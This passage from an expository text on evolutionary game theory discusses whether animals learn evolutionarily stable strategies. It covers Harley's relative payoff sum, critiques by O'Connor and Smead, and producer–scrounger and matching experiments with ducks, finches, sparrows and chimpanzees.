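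Results for other species are mixed. Green, Price and Hamburger found in *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon* that pigeons generally defected even when a computer played tit-for-tat against them. Bautista and Martín found no cooperation in coal tits, even in a weakened version of the dilemma. In *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation* (2010), rats cooperated about 60 per cent of the time against a tit-for-tat partner. That experiment used tail pinches as well as food, so the worse outcomes were painful. The 2017 zebra finch finding, that impulsiveness reduces cooperation without preventing it, probably describes the laboratory evidence as a whole better than the claim that animals cannot cooperate in this game.

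### Whether wild animals play this game

An experimenter can set the payoffs so that laboratory birds play a Prisoner's Dilemma, but field researchers have to show that payoffs in the wild have the right order. Stevens and Hauser (2004) objected that field studies of reciprocity, in which animals return help they have received, often leave unclear what the animals gain and lose. In Science News' *Trust That Bird?*, Stephens said that in many cases of cooperation, no partner turns out to benefit unless all act together. Animals in that situation have no temptation to defect. Blue jays readily cooperated when they played a game of this kind in the laboratory (Stevens and Stephens, 2004).

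In *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?*, Hammerstein raised a more basic objection, which is that the players in a repeated game cannot leave, whereas most animals can. Two animals that meet again and again may therefore be doing so because each prefers the other to the alternatives. His example is the black hamlet, a fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Two partners take turns, one releasing a small parcel of eggs and the other fertilising it. Biologists had interpreted this as tit-for-tat. But if the two fish had to stay together, neither would have a reason to cheat, since both need their eggs fertilised before nightfall. The danger is that a fish will fertilise its partner's eggs and then swim off to find another partner. Releasing the eggs in parcels limits how many it can fertilise before leaving. A model by James Friedman and Hammerstein suggested that a fish does better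 to stay, because its partner still has eggs to offer and a new partner takes time to find.

Vampire bats look more like players of a repeated game. Females roost together and sometimes give blood to a bat that has failed to feed two nights running and is in serious danger of starving. Gerald Wilkinson found in 1984 that unrelated bats were more likely to give blood to a bat that had previously fed them. But Hammerstein observed that Wilkinson did not test whether a bat that had refused to help would receive less help later. The bats might simply favour certain companions, perhaps by smell, whatever those companions did.

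In most of the convincing cases of reciprocity, the return comes quickly. Impala groom ticks from each other's heads and necks, which they cannot reach themselves. They alternate in short bouts, so each gives about as much as it gets. Standard models of the repeated game do not predict that returns will be quick, because tit-for-tat works equally well in them whether the rounds are a second or a week apart, as long as *w* is high enough. Discounting would explain the pattern, and so would the difficulty of learning to connect a favour with a much later return. An animal as impatient as the blue jays could still learn to take turns at grooming.

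## Harley's argument that evolution produces learners who reach the stable strategy

An impala that learns to take turns at grooming inherits a way of learning, not turn-taking itself. An ESS model that treats turn-taking as the inherited strategy is therefore wrong about what selection acts on, but may still predict the right behaviour. In his 1981 paper "Learning the Evolutionarily Stable Strategy", the biologist Calvin Harley gave a general reason to expect this, arguing that selection will favour learning rules that lead animals to the ESS. If so, a modeller can work out the ESS as though animals inherited it, and leave out how they learn.

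### From learning rules to the ESS

The philosopher of science O'Connor (2017), in *Evolving to Generalize*, restates the reasoning that Harley and Maynard Smith shared. It has five steps.

1. Animals inherit learning rules, and selection favours the rules that produce the most successful behaviour.
2. Learning takes up so little of an animal's life that only the behaviour it finally settles on affects its fitness.
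3. If a population's learning rule settles on something other than an ESS, some other behaviour would earn more there.
4. A mutant whose rule finds that better behaviour will spread.
5. A learning rule that no mutant can invade must therefore lead its users to the ESS.

Suppose that in a Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the resident learning rule leaves every animal playing Hawk half the time. Hawk then averages 0.5 and Dove averages 1, so the residents average 0.75. A mutant that learns to play only Dove earns 1 and spreads. Hawk becomes less common as the mutant spreads, and the mutant's advantage disappears when Hawk's frequency falls to 40 per cent, the ESS.

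Learners could also reach the ESS much faster than animals with fixed strategies. If the prize rose from 4 to 8, the ESS would move from 40 to 80 per cent Hawk. A population with fixed strategies would take many generations to get there, while learners might take only a few weeks of contests.

Maynard Smith adopted the argument in his 1982 book. In the chapter *Learning the ESS*, he used Dawkins's term "developmentally stable strategy" for behaviour that learning maintains, as selection maintains an ESS. He also borrowed Dawkins's example, an experiment that Baldwin and Meese published in 1979. They put two pigs in a box with a lever at one end and a food dispenser at the other. When a pair developed a stable routine, the dominant pig pressed the lever and rushed across to the food, while the subordinate waited at the dispenser.

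The dominant pig does all the pressing because of what each pig can learn from its rewards. Suppose that a press releases ten mouthfuls and the waiting pig eats four before the other arrives. When the dominant presses, it pushes the subordinate aside and eats the remaining six. When the subordinate presses, the dominant is already at the dispenser and eats everything. The subordinate therefore never gets food by pressing, and if it doesn't press, the dominant must press to eat. Pigs' ancestors never encountered levers, but an ESS model that assumed pigs inherited their behaviour in this game would also predict "press if dominant, wait if subordinate".

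Maynard Smith relied on Harley's argument again in 1984, when he presented game theory to psychologists and other readers of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He had a practical reason to want the argument to work, because much animal behaviour is learned, and without an argument like it ESS models would have had little to offer people who study learning.

### The relative payoff sum

Harley also proposed a specific rule, the relative payoff sum. Perepelitsa (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations*, describes it as a record of past rewards that sets the animal's motivation for each action. Let *S*ᵢ be the motivation for action *i*. The animal chooses that action with probability

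*S*ᵢ / (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₖ),

where *k* is the number of actions available. After each play it updates every motivation by

*S*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *μ*)*S*ᵢ(*t*) + *μr*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ(*t*).

*P*ᵢ(*t*) is the payoff if the animal has just taken action *i*, and zero if it has taken another. The memory factor *μ* is the share of the old motivation that fades between plays, so a reward counts for less the longer ago it came. The residual *r*ᵢ is the level to which motivation returns if the action brings no rewards. Perepelitsa suggests that residuals might represent a genetic preference for an action, in which case the animal would inherit a bias towards that action as part of its learning rule.

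The rule needs non-negative payoffs, so for Hawk–Dove we can add 3 to each. A Hawk then gets 0 against a Hawk and 7 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 3 against a Hawk and 5 against a Dove. The ESS is still 40 per cent Hawk, since adding a constant doesn't change which action does better. Suppose *μ* is 0.2, both residuals are 5, and a young animal starts with both motivations at 5. If it plays Hawk and meets a Dove, its motivation for Hawk becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 7 = 12, while its motivation for Dove stays at 5. The table shows what happens to the animal over five contests.

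| Contest | Chance of playing Hawk | What happens | Payoff | Motivation for Hawk afterwards | Motivation for Dove afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Hawk meets Dove | 7 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 71% | Hawk meets Hawk | 0 | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 68% | Dove meets Dove | 5 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 49% | Dove meets Hawk | 3 | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 42% | Hawk meets Dove | 7 | 14.9 | 10.6 |

The animal enters its sixth contest with a 58 per cent chance of playing Hawk. The fight in contest 2 went badly but hardly discouraged it, because under this rule a bad result adds no motivation but doesn't subtract any either. The animal won nothing by retreating in contest 4, but the retreat still made it more likely to play Dove, because the added 3 units turn every retreat into a small reward. Where we set zero on the payoff scale therefore affects the course of learning, although it doesn't affect the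 ESS.

Residuals keep an animal trying actions that have not brought a payoff recently. Suppose it plays Hawk twenty times in a row and gets an average payoff of 4.2. With residuals of 5, it would still have about a 16 per cent chance of playing Dove next time. Without residuals, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent and still falling, so the animal might never find out that Dove had become the better choice.

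But residuals also keep learners away from the ESS. If we ignore chance variation, a motivation stops changing when its gains balance its losses, which happens when

*S*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ/*μ*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of taking action *i* and *m*ᵢ is its average payoff. A population of animals like the one in the table settles at about 46 per cent Hawk, not 40. With residuals of 0.5, it would settle at about 41 per cent. In the population at 46 per cent, a mutant that played only Dove would earn 1.08 in the original payoffs, while the learners would average 0.93. By Harley's own standard, his rule is then unstable unless the residuals are very small or the animals need them to cope with change.

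Perepelitsa worked out what large populations of such learners do in games with two actions. If one action is always better, all of them learn it, provided they forget nothing or have no residuals. If there are two stable outcomes, as with tit-for-tat and constant defection, which one the learners reach depends on the population's initial average behaviour. In a game like Hawk–Dove, learners who forget nothing bring the population's average to the equilibrium, but individuals generally keep playing different mixtures. At equilibrium, both actions have the same average payoff, so no individual's experience favours either. Someone who recorded only how often the animals fought would think Harley's prediction was correct, even if hardly any individual was playing the ESS.

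### Gaps in the argument

In a commentary on Maynard Smith's 1984 article, Hammerstein and the economist Reinhard Selten argued that Harley's argument had gaps. The step from a better behaviour to a better learning rule is hard to justify, because an animal uses its learning rule in many situations. A mutation that improves what a bird learns about fighting may worsen what it learns about food. A rule that fails to reach the ESS in fights could therefore persist if every mutation that corrected the fault did more harm elsewhere.

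The argument also does not show that a rule which learns the ESS will take over. In the population that played Hawk half the time, the most successful mutant learned to play only Dove and earned 1. A mutant that learned the ESS would have earned 0.8, more than the residents but less than the Dove-only mutant. Harley's reasoning shows at most that rules which miss the ESS are vulnerable, not that any rule is safe. In games without an ESS, such as the one Haigh constructed, a stable rule would have no ESS to learn.

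Harley's argument also treats the other learners as a fixed average environment. This is reasonable if a rare mutant meets a different opponent each time, because no opponent meets it often enough to learn from it. But the two pigs met only each other, and each pig's behaviour determined what the other could learn, so neither had a fixed environment. When animals meet repeatedly, the best reply to what a partner does now may not be the most beneficial behaviour once the partner has adjusted. For example, an animal that attacks persistently may teach its rival to give way.

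Alasdair Houston and Brian Sumida examined a related problem in their 1987 paper "Learning rules, matching and frequency dependence". The psychologist Richard Herrnstein had found that laboratory animals tend to divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they have obtained from each option, a pattern called matching. If an animal matches exactly, every option it uses must yield the same average reward per choice. The actions in use at a mixed ESS also have equal payoffs, so an animal that matches may seem to have learned the ESS.

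The answer depends on why the payoffs changed. Suppose that a visit to a rich patch brings 10 − 8*p* items of food, where *p* is the share of visits that go to that patch, and that a visit to a poor patch always brings 4. In a large flock, no single bird can change *p* much. Birds should move to the rich patch until it is no better than the poor one, which happens when *p* is 0.75. Matching produces this distribution, which is the ESS.

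If one bird has both patches to itself and follows the matching rule, it still makes 75 per cent of its visits to the rich patch and averages 4 items a visit. Because its own visits deplete that patch, it would do better to make only 37.5 per cent of its visits there, which would raise its average to 5.1. Matching works in a crowd but fails a lone bird because the rule compares average payoffs and ignores how one more visit affects the payoff from the bird's other visits.

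Animals do make mistakes of roughly this type. In 1981 the psychologist James Mazur reported that optimisation theory failed to predict how pigeons chose between two keys in an experiment. A defender of Harley could plausibly answer that wild pigeons feed in flocks, where a rule of this kind works well. But that concedes that predicting what the bird will do requires knowing the rule and where it evolved.

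### Success while learning

Even a learning rule that eventually reaches the ESS may perform badly before then. Harley's argument leaves this out because it is based only on the behaviour learners finally settle on. O'Connor tested whether the omission matters using generalisation, a very common feature of learning in which an animal that has learned to respond to one thing responds the same way to similar things. Mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and insects all generalise, although this can prevent them from finding the best response to each thing.

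O'Connor's simplest model has two situations and two actions, with a reward of 2 for the right action and 1 for the wrong one. Her learner works much like Harley's, but without forgetting. It starts out equally inclined to each action, and every reward makes it more likely to repeat that action in that situation. Without generalisation, the learner eventually makes the right choice every time. If it also carries over a tenth of each reward to the other situation, it never chooses correctly more than about five times in six, because success in one situation keeps encouraging the wrong action in the other. If it carries over the whole reward, it can't distinguish the situations and does no better than chance.

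She then simulated learners that faced between 100 and 500 situations, arranged along a line so that neighbouring situations called for similar actions. Actions closer to the ideal one brought larger rewards. Each run lasted between 1,000 and a million rounds. The learner that did not generalise did best in the longest runs with the fewest situations. The learners that generalised most widely did best in short runs with many situations, unless only nearly ideal actions brought a large reward.

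Generalising probably helps because a learner has too few rounds to learn each situation separately. With 100 situations and 1,000 rounds, it meets each situation about ten times, so a learner that treats every situation separately cannot try most of the 100 actions available in each. A learner that generalises can instead use a fairly good action from a neighbouring situation. O'Connor let five learning rules compete under the replicator equation and gave the population a new problem every 1,000 rounds. A rule with a moderate amount of generalisation took over, although it could never learn the optimal strategy, which is the only ESS of the game.

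O'Connor got similar results when she simulated other ways of learning, in which success with an action in one situation also made learners less likely to take that action in other situations, or learners gave more weight to recent experience. She also found that generalisation could evolve when animals had to unlearn old responses after a change. Her model may understate the benefit of generalising, since animals often have few actions to choose from. A bird learning about blackberries meets many combinations of size, colour and smell, but can only eat a berry or leave it, so generalising causes mistakes only near the boundary between good and bad berries.

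This objection to Harley has two limits. First, the model has a single player whose payoffs do not depend on what others do, so it tests the effect of neglecting the learning period but not the effect of frequency dependence, although O'Connor had earlier found similar results in a signalling game. Second, a better rule could replace the winning one. Real animals often generalise at first and then learn to discriminate when the difference matters, and O'Connor notes that a rule combining the two could do better than either. Selection might thus produce animals that come close to the ESS late in life but spend much of their lives away from it.

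### Why learn at all?

If learning only gets an animal to the ESS, an animal that inherits the ESS does just as well. Rory Smead made this point in 2012, and O'Connor notes that Maynard Smith was already aware of it. In a Hawk–Dove population at the ESS, every animal gets a payoff of 1.2. If learning lowers this by 0.1, because it requires a larger brain or takes time and leads to mistakes, a learner gets 1.1, and animals that inherit a 40 per cent chance of playing Hawk will replace it. This is awkward for Harley's argument, because learners that reach the ESS would replace those that miss it but then lose to animals that don't learn.

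In *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*, Smead and Zollman (2009) examined whether interaction with other animals could be enough to preserve learning. Their learner plays repeatedly against one partner and works out the best reply to it, but the ability to learn lowers its fitness by a fixed amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner discovers that defection is better but does worse than a fixed defector, which doesn't need to learn this. Learners also disappear from games in which the best choice is to do what one's partner does. No population made up entirely of learners is an ESS in any symmetric two-strategy game.

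Hawk–Dove is a partial exception, because the benefit of learning in this game depends on whether the population is a mixture of lifelong Hawks and Doves or consists of animals that randomise. With the payoffs used above, a learner in the mixed population gives way to each Hawk and attacks each Dove. If 40 per cent of its partners are Hawks, it averages 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, twice what the others earn, before subtracting the fitness it loses by learning. If every partner instead has a 40 per cent chance of playing Hawk, there is nothing useful to learn about any of them, and the learner earns 1.2 minus that loss. So learners can invade only the mixed population, although both populations are equally stable when all animals have fixed strategies. Learners do not take over completely, because fixed Hawks do well against partners that learn to yield.

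Smead and Zollman concluded that frequency dependence is probably not enough to maintain learning if learning reduces fitness by a reasonable amount. In their models, learning often spreads at first and declines later, as animals that inherit the successful behaviour replace those that have to learn it. This resembles part of the Baldwin effect.

The usual reply is that environments vary, and a fixed strategy cannot change with them. Suppose that young animals settle at random in one of two habitats. In one, the first of two actions pays 2 and the second pays nothing, and in the other it is the reverse. An animal with a fixed action averages 1. A learner guesses for a fraction *f* of its life, earning 1 on average, and then earns 2. If learning costs *c*, its average is

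*f* + 2(1 − *f*) − *c* = 2 − *f* − *c*,

which is more than 1 as long as *f* + *c* is less than 1. In this example, learning can be worthwhile even if it is slow and expensive.

But the reply undermines another part of Harley's argument. If an animal needs 5 per cent of its life to learn a habitat and settles only once, it behaves optimally for the remaining 95 per cent, and the modeller can reasonably ignore the learning period. If it has to learn afresh ten times, it spends half its life learning. Frequent change makes learning more necessary but leaves the animal less time to use the behaviour it finally settles on. O'Connor's objection is therefore strongest for short-lived animals and for conditions that change within a lifetime. It is weaker where conditions differ from place to place or between generations but stay the same throughout an animal's life.

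An animal may also be unable to tell that conditions have changed. Dridi and Lehmann (2014), in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, modelled animals that play a game with fluctuating payoffs and assumed that they cannot detect which version they are playing. In a hypothetical Hawk–Dove game with an injury cost of 10 and a prize that is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the ESS is 40 per cent Hawk for the small prize and 80 per cent for the large one. Animals that cannot tell the prizes apart can at best learn the ESS for the average game, which is 60 per cent. A biologist who could see the prize would think they were playing the wrong strategy in every contest, although they had learned as much as they could. Animals with a fixed strategy could also evolve to play Hawk 60 per cent of the time, so this kind of variation gives learners no advantage over them.

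### The behavioural gambit

If it worked, Harley's argument would justify what Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau later named the behavioural gambit, the assumption that learning does not stop animals from behaving in the best way. That assumption could fail even where the phenotypic gambit holds. Even if every learning rule were available to selection, there might be none that works perfectly in all the situations where the same rule has to be used. Fawcett and colleagues therefore proposed treating the mechanism, rather than the behaviour it produces, as the target of selection.

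An apparent mistake in laboratory experiments may therefore come from a learning rule suited to a changing environment. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, discusses birds, insects and fish that choose between two foods they have learned about separately. The animals prefer the food they ate when they were hungry, even if the other is just as profitable or, in some experiments, more so. This is a mistake in a stable environment, but it can be useful if conditions alternate slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between them, and the animal can't directly perceive which conditions it is in. Hunger is then a sign that conditions are poor, which is also when a wrong choice is most dangerous. In evolutionary simulations of such environments, selection favoured animals that learned more strongly from food they ate when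 hungry.

Explanations like this are easy to invent, because almost any mistake would have been useful in some imaginable environment. The same review warns against such storytelling and calls for predictions about which species should show a bias most strongly. One bias that could be tested this way is the contrast effect, in which an animal responds differently to a reward if it has recently had a better or worse one. Experiments have found it in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, chickens or pigeons. If fluctuating conditions explain such biases, some of them should be stronger in animals that depend on patchy, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers. Ancestry could also explain a difference between species, so the comparison would have to account for it.

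Defenders of the simpler method can accept much of this. The review itself grants that simple models have revealed important general principles, and that a model as complicated as the real world would be of little use. An ESS model requires an estimate of the payoffs, while a model of learning also requires the animal's rate of forgetting, its initial biases and how much it explores. The general model that Dridi and Lehmann used also has a parameter for how much an animal learns from the payoffs of actions it did not take. With so many quantities to choose, a modeller can fit a wide range of behaviour, so agreement with observation is weaker evidence for the model. When an ESS prediction fails, it is at least clear that the model has left something out.

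Defenders of the ESS can also keep the concept and change what counts as a strategy. O'Connor points out that if each learning rule is treated as a strategy, and everything an animal earns is counted, including while it learns, then the generalising rule that won in her simulations meets the definition of an ESS among the rules that competed. This fits Maynard Smith's definition, under which a strategy covers all the circumstances an individual might meet. But defenders can then no longer use Harley's shortcut of finding the stable behaviour in each game separately and assuming that evolved learners will end up there.

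How much animals lose in practice depends on how quickly they learn compared with how quickly their circumstances change. Most of what biologists know about this comes from studies of animals looking for food. ESS models are just as often about fighting, mating and caring for young, where an animal may get only a few chances to learn and a single mistake can be fatal. In 2013 Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau listed three priorities for research: detailed studies of learning outside foraging, theoretical work on how learning rules evolve, and measurements of how individual differences in learning affect fitness.

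## Experiments on animals that learn which strategy to use

Biologists have tested learning in games mainly with food, because an experimenter can set the payoffs in seeds or bread, calculate the equilibrium beforehand and watch the same individuals for days. If a flock moves to a new equilibrium when the payoffs change, with no births or deaths in between, selection on inherited strategies can't have caused the move. But this doesn't show that the animals learned, because they might all have inherited a conditional rule, such as "join other birds when food is hard to find", that depends on present conditions rather than past rewards. A stronger test gives animals different experiences and then puts them in identical conditions. They should then behave alike if they follow only a conditional rule, but differ for at least a while if they have learned.

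### Thirty-three ducks and two bread throwers

*Competitive Foraging in Mallards* (Harper 1982) describes feeding trials with a flock of 33 wild ducks on a lake in Cambridge's botanic garden. Two people stood 20 metres apart and threw pieces of bread of known weight at regular intervals. To predict how the ducks would divide between the two sites, Harper used the ideal free distribution, a model in which animals know how good each feeding place is and can go wherever they like. Suppose one site receives 48 grams of bread a minute and the other 24. With 22 ducks at the first and 11 at the second, each duck gets about 2.2 grams a minute. A duck that moved to the richer site would get 2.1, and one that moved to the poorer site would get 2.0. No duck can gain by moving, so this split is a Nash equilibrium.

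Harper ran 24 trials with this two-to-one ratio. From 80 seconds after the first throw, the average number of ducks at the poorer site did not differ significantly from 11. In 29 trials with equal supplies, the flock split about evenly on average. In individual trials, the poorer site ended up with 8 to 13 ducks when supplies were unequal, and one site attracted 10 to 23 when they were equal.

Eighty seconds is too short for selection to act, and too short for the ducks to have learned from what they ate in that trial, since very few had eaten at either site by then. A rule like Harley's, which requires a record of rewards from each option, could not have produced the split so quickly unless the ducks already had some relevant experience.

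The ducks seem to have judged the sites from a distance by how often bread hit the water. To test this, Harper had both people throw at the same rate but made the pieces at one site twice as heavy. At first the ducks split evenly, as if the sites were equally good. After about 260 seconds the number at the poorer site began to fall, and by 380 seconds it was close to 11. The ducks therefore had a second, slower way of comparing the sites, and by then they had had time to sample both.

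Harper also suggested a rule simple enough to work at this speed. A duck that sees a third of the bread landing at one site goes there with probability one third, regardless of what the other ducks do. If all the ducks in a flock of 33 followed this rule, an average of 11 would go to the poorer site, and usually between 8 and 14. The variation between trials fitted this rule in November and January but not in December, when four dominant ducks nearly always fed together. The number of ducks at the poorer site averaged 9.3 when these four were there and 14.0 when they were at the richer site, apparently because the other ducks were avoiding them.

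In 11 trials with a single feeding site, six ducks took 59 per cent of the bread, so they averaged about six and a half times as much each as the other ducks. The number of ducks at each site matched the model's prediction, but the ducks did not get the equal payoffs that the model assumes. Siegfried (2006), in *A Beautiful Math*, a popular book on game theory, left out this inequality and concluded that "Ducks know how to play game theory". Harper was more careful and called his own rule "simple (-minded)". The public fed these ducks every day, so they could have learned long before the experiment that frequent splashes mean more food. They could also have inherited a tendency to swim towards splashes.

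Even comparing head counts with food supplies can go wrong if the supplies vary. Suppose a poor site always receives 10 items, while another receives 10 on one day and 90 on the next. If the animals match the food exactly, 50 per cent of them will be at the poor site on the first day and 10 per cent on the second, an average of 30 per cent. But the poor site receives only 17 per cent of the food over the two days, so a researcher who compared the averages would conclude that too many animals went there. Earn and Johnstone (1997), in *A systematic error in tests of ideal free theory*, traced this mistake through hundreds of studies. Harper avoided it by keeping the ratio of food between the sites fixed within each set of trials.

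### Finding food or joining the finder

While the ducks chose between places, animals in the producer–scrounger game choose between ways of getting food. A producer searches for food, and a scrounger watches for others to find food and then joins them. Barnard and Sibly proposed the game in 1981 after watching house sparrows. *Personality Traits and Producer Behavior* describes the usual model, which Vickery and colleagues published in 1991. The model predicts the share of producers from flock size, the amount of food in a patch and the amount the finder eats before others arrive.

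Let a flock contain *G* birds, of which a share *P* are producers, and let each producer find one patch an hour. A patch holds *F* items. The finder eats *a* of them alone, and then divides the rest equally with all the scroungers. If *n* = 1 + (1 − *P*)*G* is the number of birds that share the remainder, the hourly payoffs are

producer: *a* + (*F* − *a*)/*n*

scrounger: *PG*(*F* − *a*)/*n*.

Setting these equal gives

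*P* = *a*/*F* + 1/*G*.

If ten birds feed on patches of 20 items, and the finder of each patch eats 4 items alone, *P* is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The table shows what happens at, below and above this frequency.

| Scroungers in a flock of ten | Producer's items per hour | Scrounger's items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

Scroungers get a lot of food when few birds scrounge. As more birds take it up, each find is split among more birds and fewer birds are searching. The flock as a whole then gets less food, just as a population of Doves does worse when Hawks spread. If all ten birds searched, each would get 20 items an hour instead of 6.

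### Finches and sparrows with different pasts

Mottley and Giraldeau (2000), in *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria*, were the first to measure the payoffs of both roles and then test whether birds reached the equilibrium. They used three captive flocks of spice finches, which are small seed-eating birds, and an apparatus in which a bird could play only one role at a time. As scrounging became more common, the scroungers' feeding rate fell steeply and linearly, while the producers' rate fell only slightly or not at all. From these measurements, the researchers predicted the frequency of scrounging at which birds in both roles would feed at the same rate. When the birds could switch roles freely, each flock reached its predicted frequency after five to eight days.

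The finches changed their behavior much more slowly than the ducks, so they had time to learn from rewards. But they could also have followed an inherited rule that takes several days to have its full effect, such as one that makes a bird scrounge more as it gets hungrier.

Morand-Ferron and Giraldeau (2010), in *Learning behaviorally stable solutions to producer–scrounger games*, compared these explanations by giving flocks of the same species different training. Some flocks first lived under food conditions that favoured a lot of scrounging, and others under conditions that favoured little. All the flocks then went through the same two test phases, in which the predicted frequency of scrounging first fell and then rose. The birds from the high-scrounging conditions kept scrounging more than the others. A fixed rule alone cannot explain this difference, because both groups now faced the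 same conditions. Within each phase, the birds also became more efficient at scrounging, as one would expect if they were learning.

The same result is evidence against full convergence. If identical conditions have a single equilibrium frequency, two groups that scrounge at different rates cannot both have reached it. Morand-Ferron and Giraldeau could detect learning because the birds' training still affected their behavior, which it would not have done if the flocks had adjusted perfectly.

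House sparrows give even clearer evidence of individual learning. Katsnelson, Motro and colleagues (2008), in *Early experience affects producer–scrounger foraging tendencies in the house sparrow*, raised nestlings by hand and got them to treat a stuffed female sparrow as their mother. They trained 18 of these birds, in two cohorts of nine, giving each bird 16 three-minute sessions on a board with small wells. For half of the birds, the stuffed female pecked only at wells that contained fly larvae, so following her brought food. For the other half, she pecked at empty wells and the larvae were elsewhere. The experimenters took account of nest when dividing the birds and otherwise assigned them at random, so inherited differences are unlikely to explain the result.

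They then put each cohort into an aviary to feed together. In the first cohort, birds whose "mother" had found food joined others in 66 per cent of their feeding attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the rest. In the second, the figures were 77 and 48 per cent. The difference was statistically significant in the second cohort and in the two combined, but not in the first alone. It persisted through all seven days in the aviary, although training had taken less than an hour in total.

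Individuals within each training group still differed a lot. Some of this variation may have been genetic, and some may have come from luck or hunger. A sparrow could inherit an initial leaning towards one role and then learn to use that role more or less often. The birds were very young, so the experiment doesn't show whether adults are as easy to influence.

A learning rule is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody has yet observed. Afshar (2015), in *Decision Making by Learning Rules in a Frequency Dependent Task*, built a model of the producer–scrounger game in which each bird keeps an estimate of what each tactic pays. After using a tactic, the bird updates that estimate by the linear operator rule,

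new estimate = *x* × old estimate + (1 − *x*) × latest payoff,

where *x* is the weight it gives to the past. If *x* is 0.8 and the old estimate is 6, a visit that yields nothing lowers the estimate to 4.8. The model predicted that birds would scrounge more when patches varied in richness than when all patches were the same.

Afshar, Carolyn Hall and Luc-Alain Giraldeau tested this with four flocks of five male zebra finches. Each flock fed for five days on patches of constant richness and for five days on variable ones. The birds scrounged more as they gained experience with the variable patches, which matched the model's prediction.

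But an ordinary equilibrium model can make the same prediction. Suppose a finder can eat four items before others arrive. If every patch holds ten, the finder gets 40 per cent of the food alone. If half the patches hold two items and half hold 18, the finder eats two alone in the poor patches and four in the rich ones, or 30 per cent overall. Searching is then less rewarding relative to joining, and the equilibrium shifts towards scrounging. The change came with experience, which points to learning, because a bird cannot tell that patches vary until it has visited several. But many learning rules besides the linear operator could explain it.

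### Sampling while others sample

An animal has to try an option to learn its value, and a small sample can mislead it. In *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, Ilan, Katsnelson and colleagues (2013) let sparrows search for seeds in wells of coloured sand. Yellow sand always hid one seed. Green sand hid about 80 seeds, but only one time in ten, so it was eight times as rewarding on average. Some sparrows came to prefer green and others yellow, depending on their luck while sampling. A bird that tries ten green wells has a 35 per cent chance of finding nothing, and if it then gives up on green sand, it will never learn that green is better on average. The birds that preferred yellow lost less than they would have alone, because they could sometimes join a companion at a rich green well.

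In a game, the value of an option also changes as other animals learn. Suppose all ten birds in the flock described above are young, and each begins by scrounging half the time. On average there are five scroungers, each getting 13.3 items an hour, while each producer gets 6.7, so every bird learns that scrounging yields more food. But if nine of them act on this, each scrounger gets only 1.6 items an hour, and what the birds learned while sampling is no longer true.

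Katsnelson, Motro and colleagues used simulations in *Evolution of learned strategy choice in a frequency-dependent game* to test whether learning which tactic to use could evolve. An earlier analysis had concluded that learning by some animals prevents it from evolving in others, because once a few learners have switched between tactics until both work equally well, a bird with a fixed tactic does just as well without learning. The new simulations gave the birds explicit learning rules, and learning spread to the whole population when the environment fluctuated enough and individuals differed in which tactic suited them better. Without enough fluctuation or such differences, inherited choices tended to win.

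Individual differences probably help because they give each bird something stable to learn. A sparrow that is good at pushing others aside may do well by scrounging even when many others scrounge.

Learning did less well in Afshar's own evolutionary simulations, where learners competed with animals that always used one tactic and with animals that randomised in inherited proportions. In a constant environment, animals with a single fixed tactic became the most common type. In changing environments, learners had a slight advantage but never took over completely. Afshar concluded that biologists can usually ignore learning when predicting a group's average behaviour in a constant environment, but should be wary of doing so when studying individuals or changing conditions. In both sets of simulations, a stable environment favoured inherited choices. The results differ on whether change can make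 every animal a learner, which seems to depend on the learning rule and on how much the animals differ.

Wild great tits seem to specialise in one strategy rather than switch constantly. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, studied five subpopulations at a feeding task that the birds had to learn from one another. Within four weeks, the birds in every subpopulation had divided into producers and scroungers, and individuals kept to their roles over three years. Birds that arrived late or learned the task slowly were more likely to scrounge, so experience may have created the division, although observers who saw only the stable roles might have taken them for two inherited types, like the throat colours of side-blotched lizards. A bird that can't yet work the feeder gets little food by searching, and once it has learned to scrounge it may have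 no reason to change. The data would also fit another explanation, in which birds inherit differences in learning ability and these lead to different roles.

### Chimpanzees at touch screens

Foraging birds compete with the whole flock, whereas *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) studied competition between two individuals that knew each other. The six chimpanzees formed three pairs, each a mother and her offspring. Both animals in a pair chose freely, but each of the blue jays in the Prisoner's Dilemma had faced a trained stooge.

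Two chimpanzees each touched a square on the left or right of a screen. The Matcher won pieces of apple if both chose the same side, and the Mismatcher won if they chose different sides. The experimenters changed the Matcher's rewards across three versions of the game but kept the Mismatcher's the same. Counterintuitively, the theory predicts that only the Mismatcher should change its behaviour.

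Suppose a match on the left brings the Matcher three pieces of apple and a match on the right brings one. If the Mismatcher chose each side equally often, the Matcher would do best to go left every time, and the Mismatcher could then always win by going right. But if the Mismatcher always went right, the Matcher would go right too. The two sides bring the Matcher the same average reward only when the Mismatcher goes right three quarters of the time, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. If a match on the left is worth four times as much as one on the right, the Mismatcher must go right 80 per cent of the time. The Matcher should choose each side half the time in both cases, since the Mismatcher's rewards do not change.

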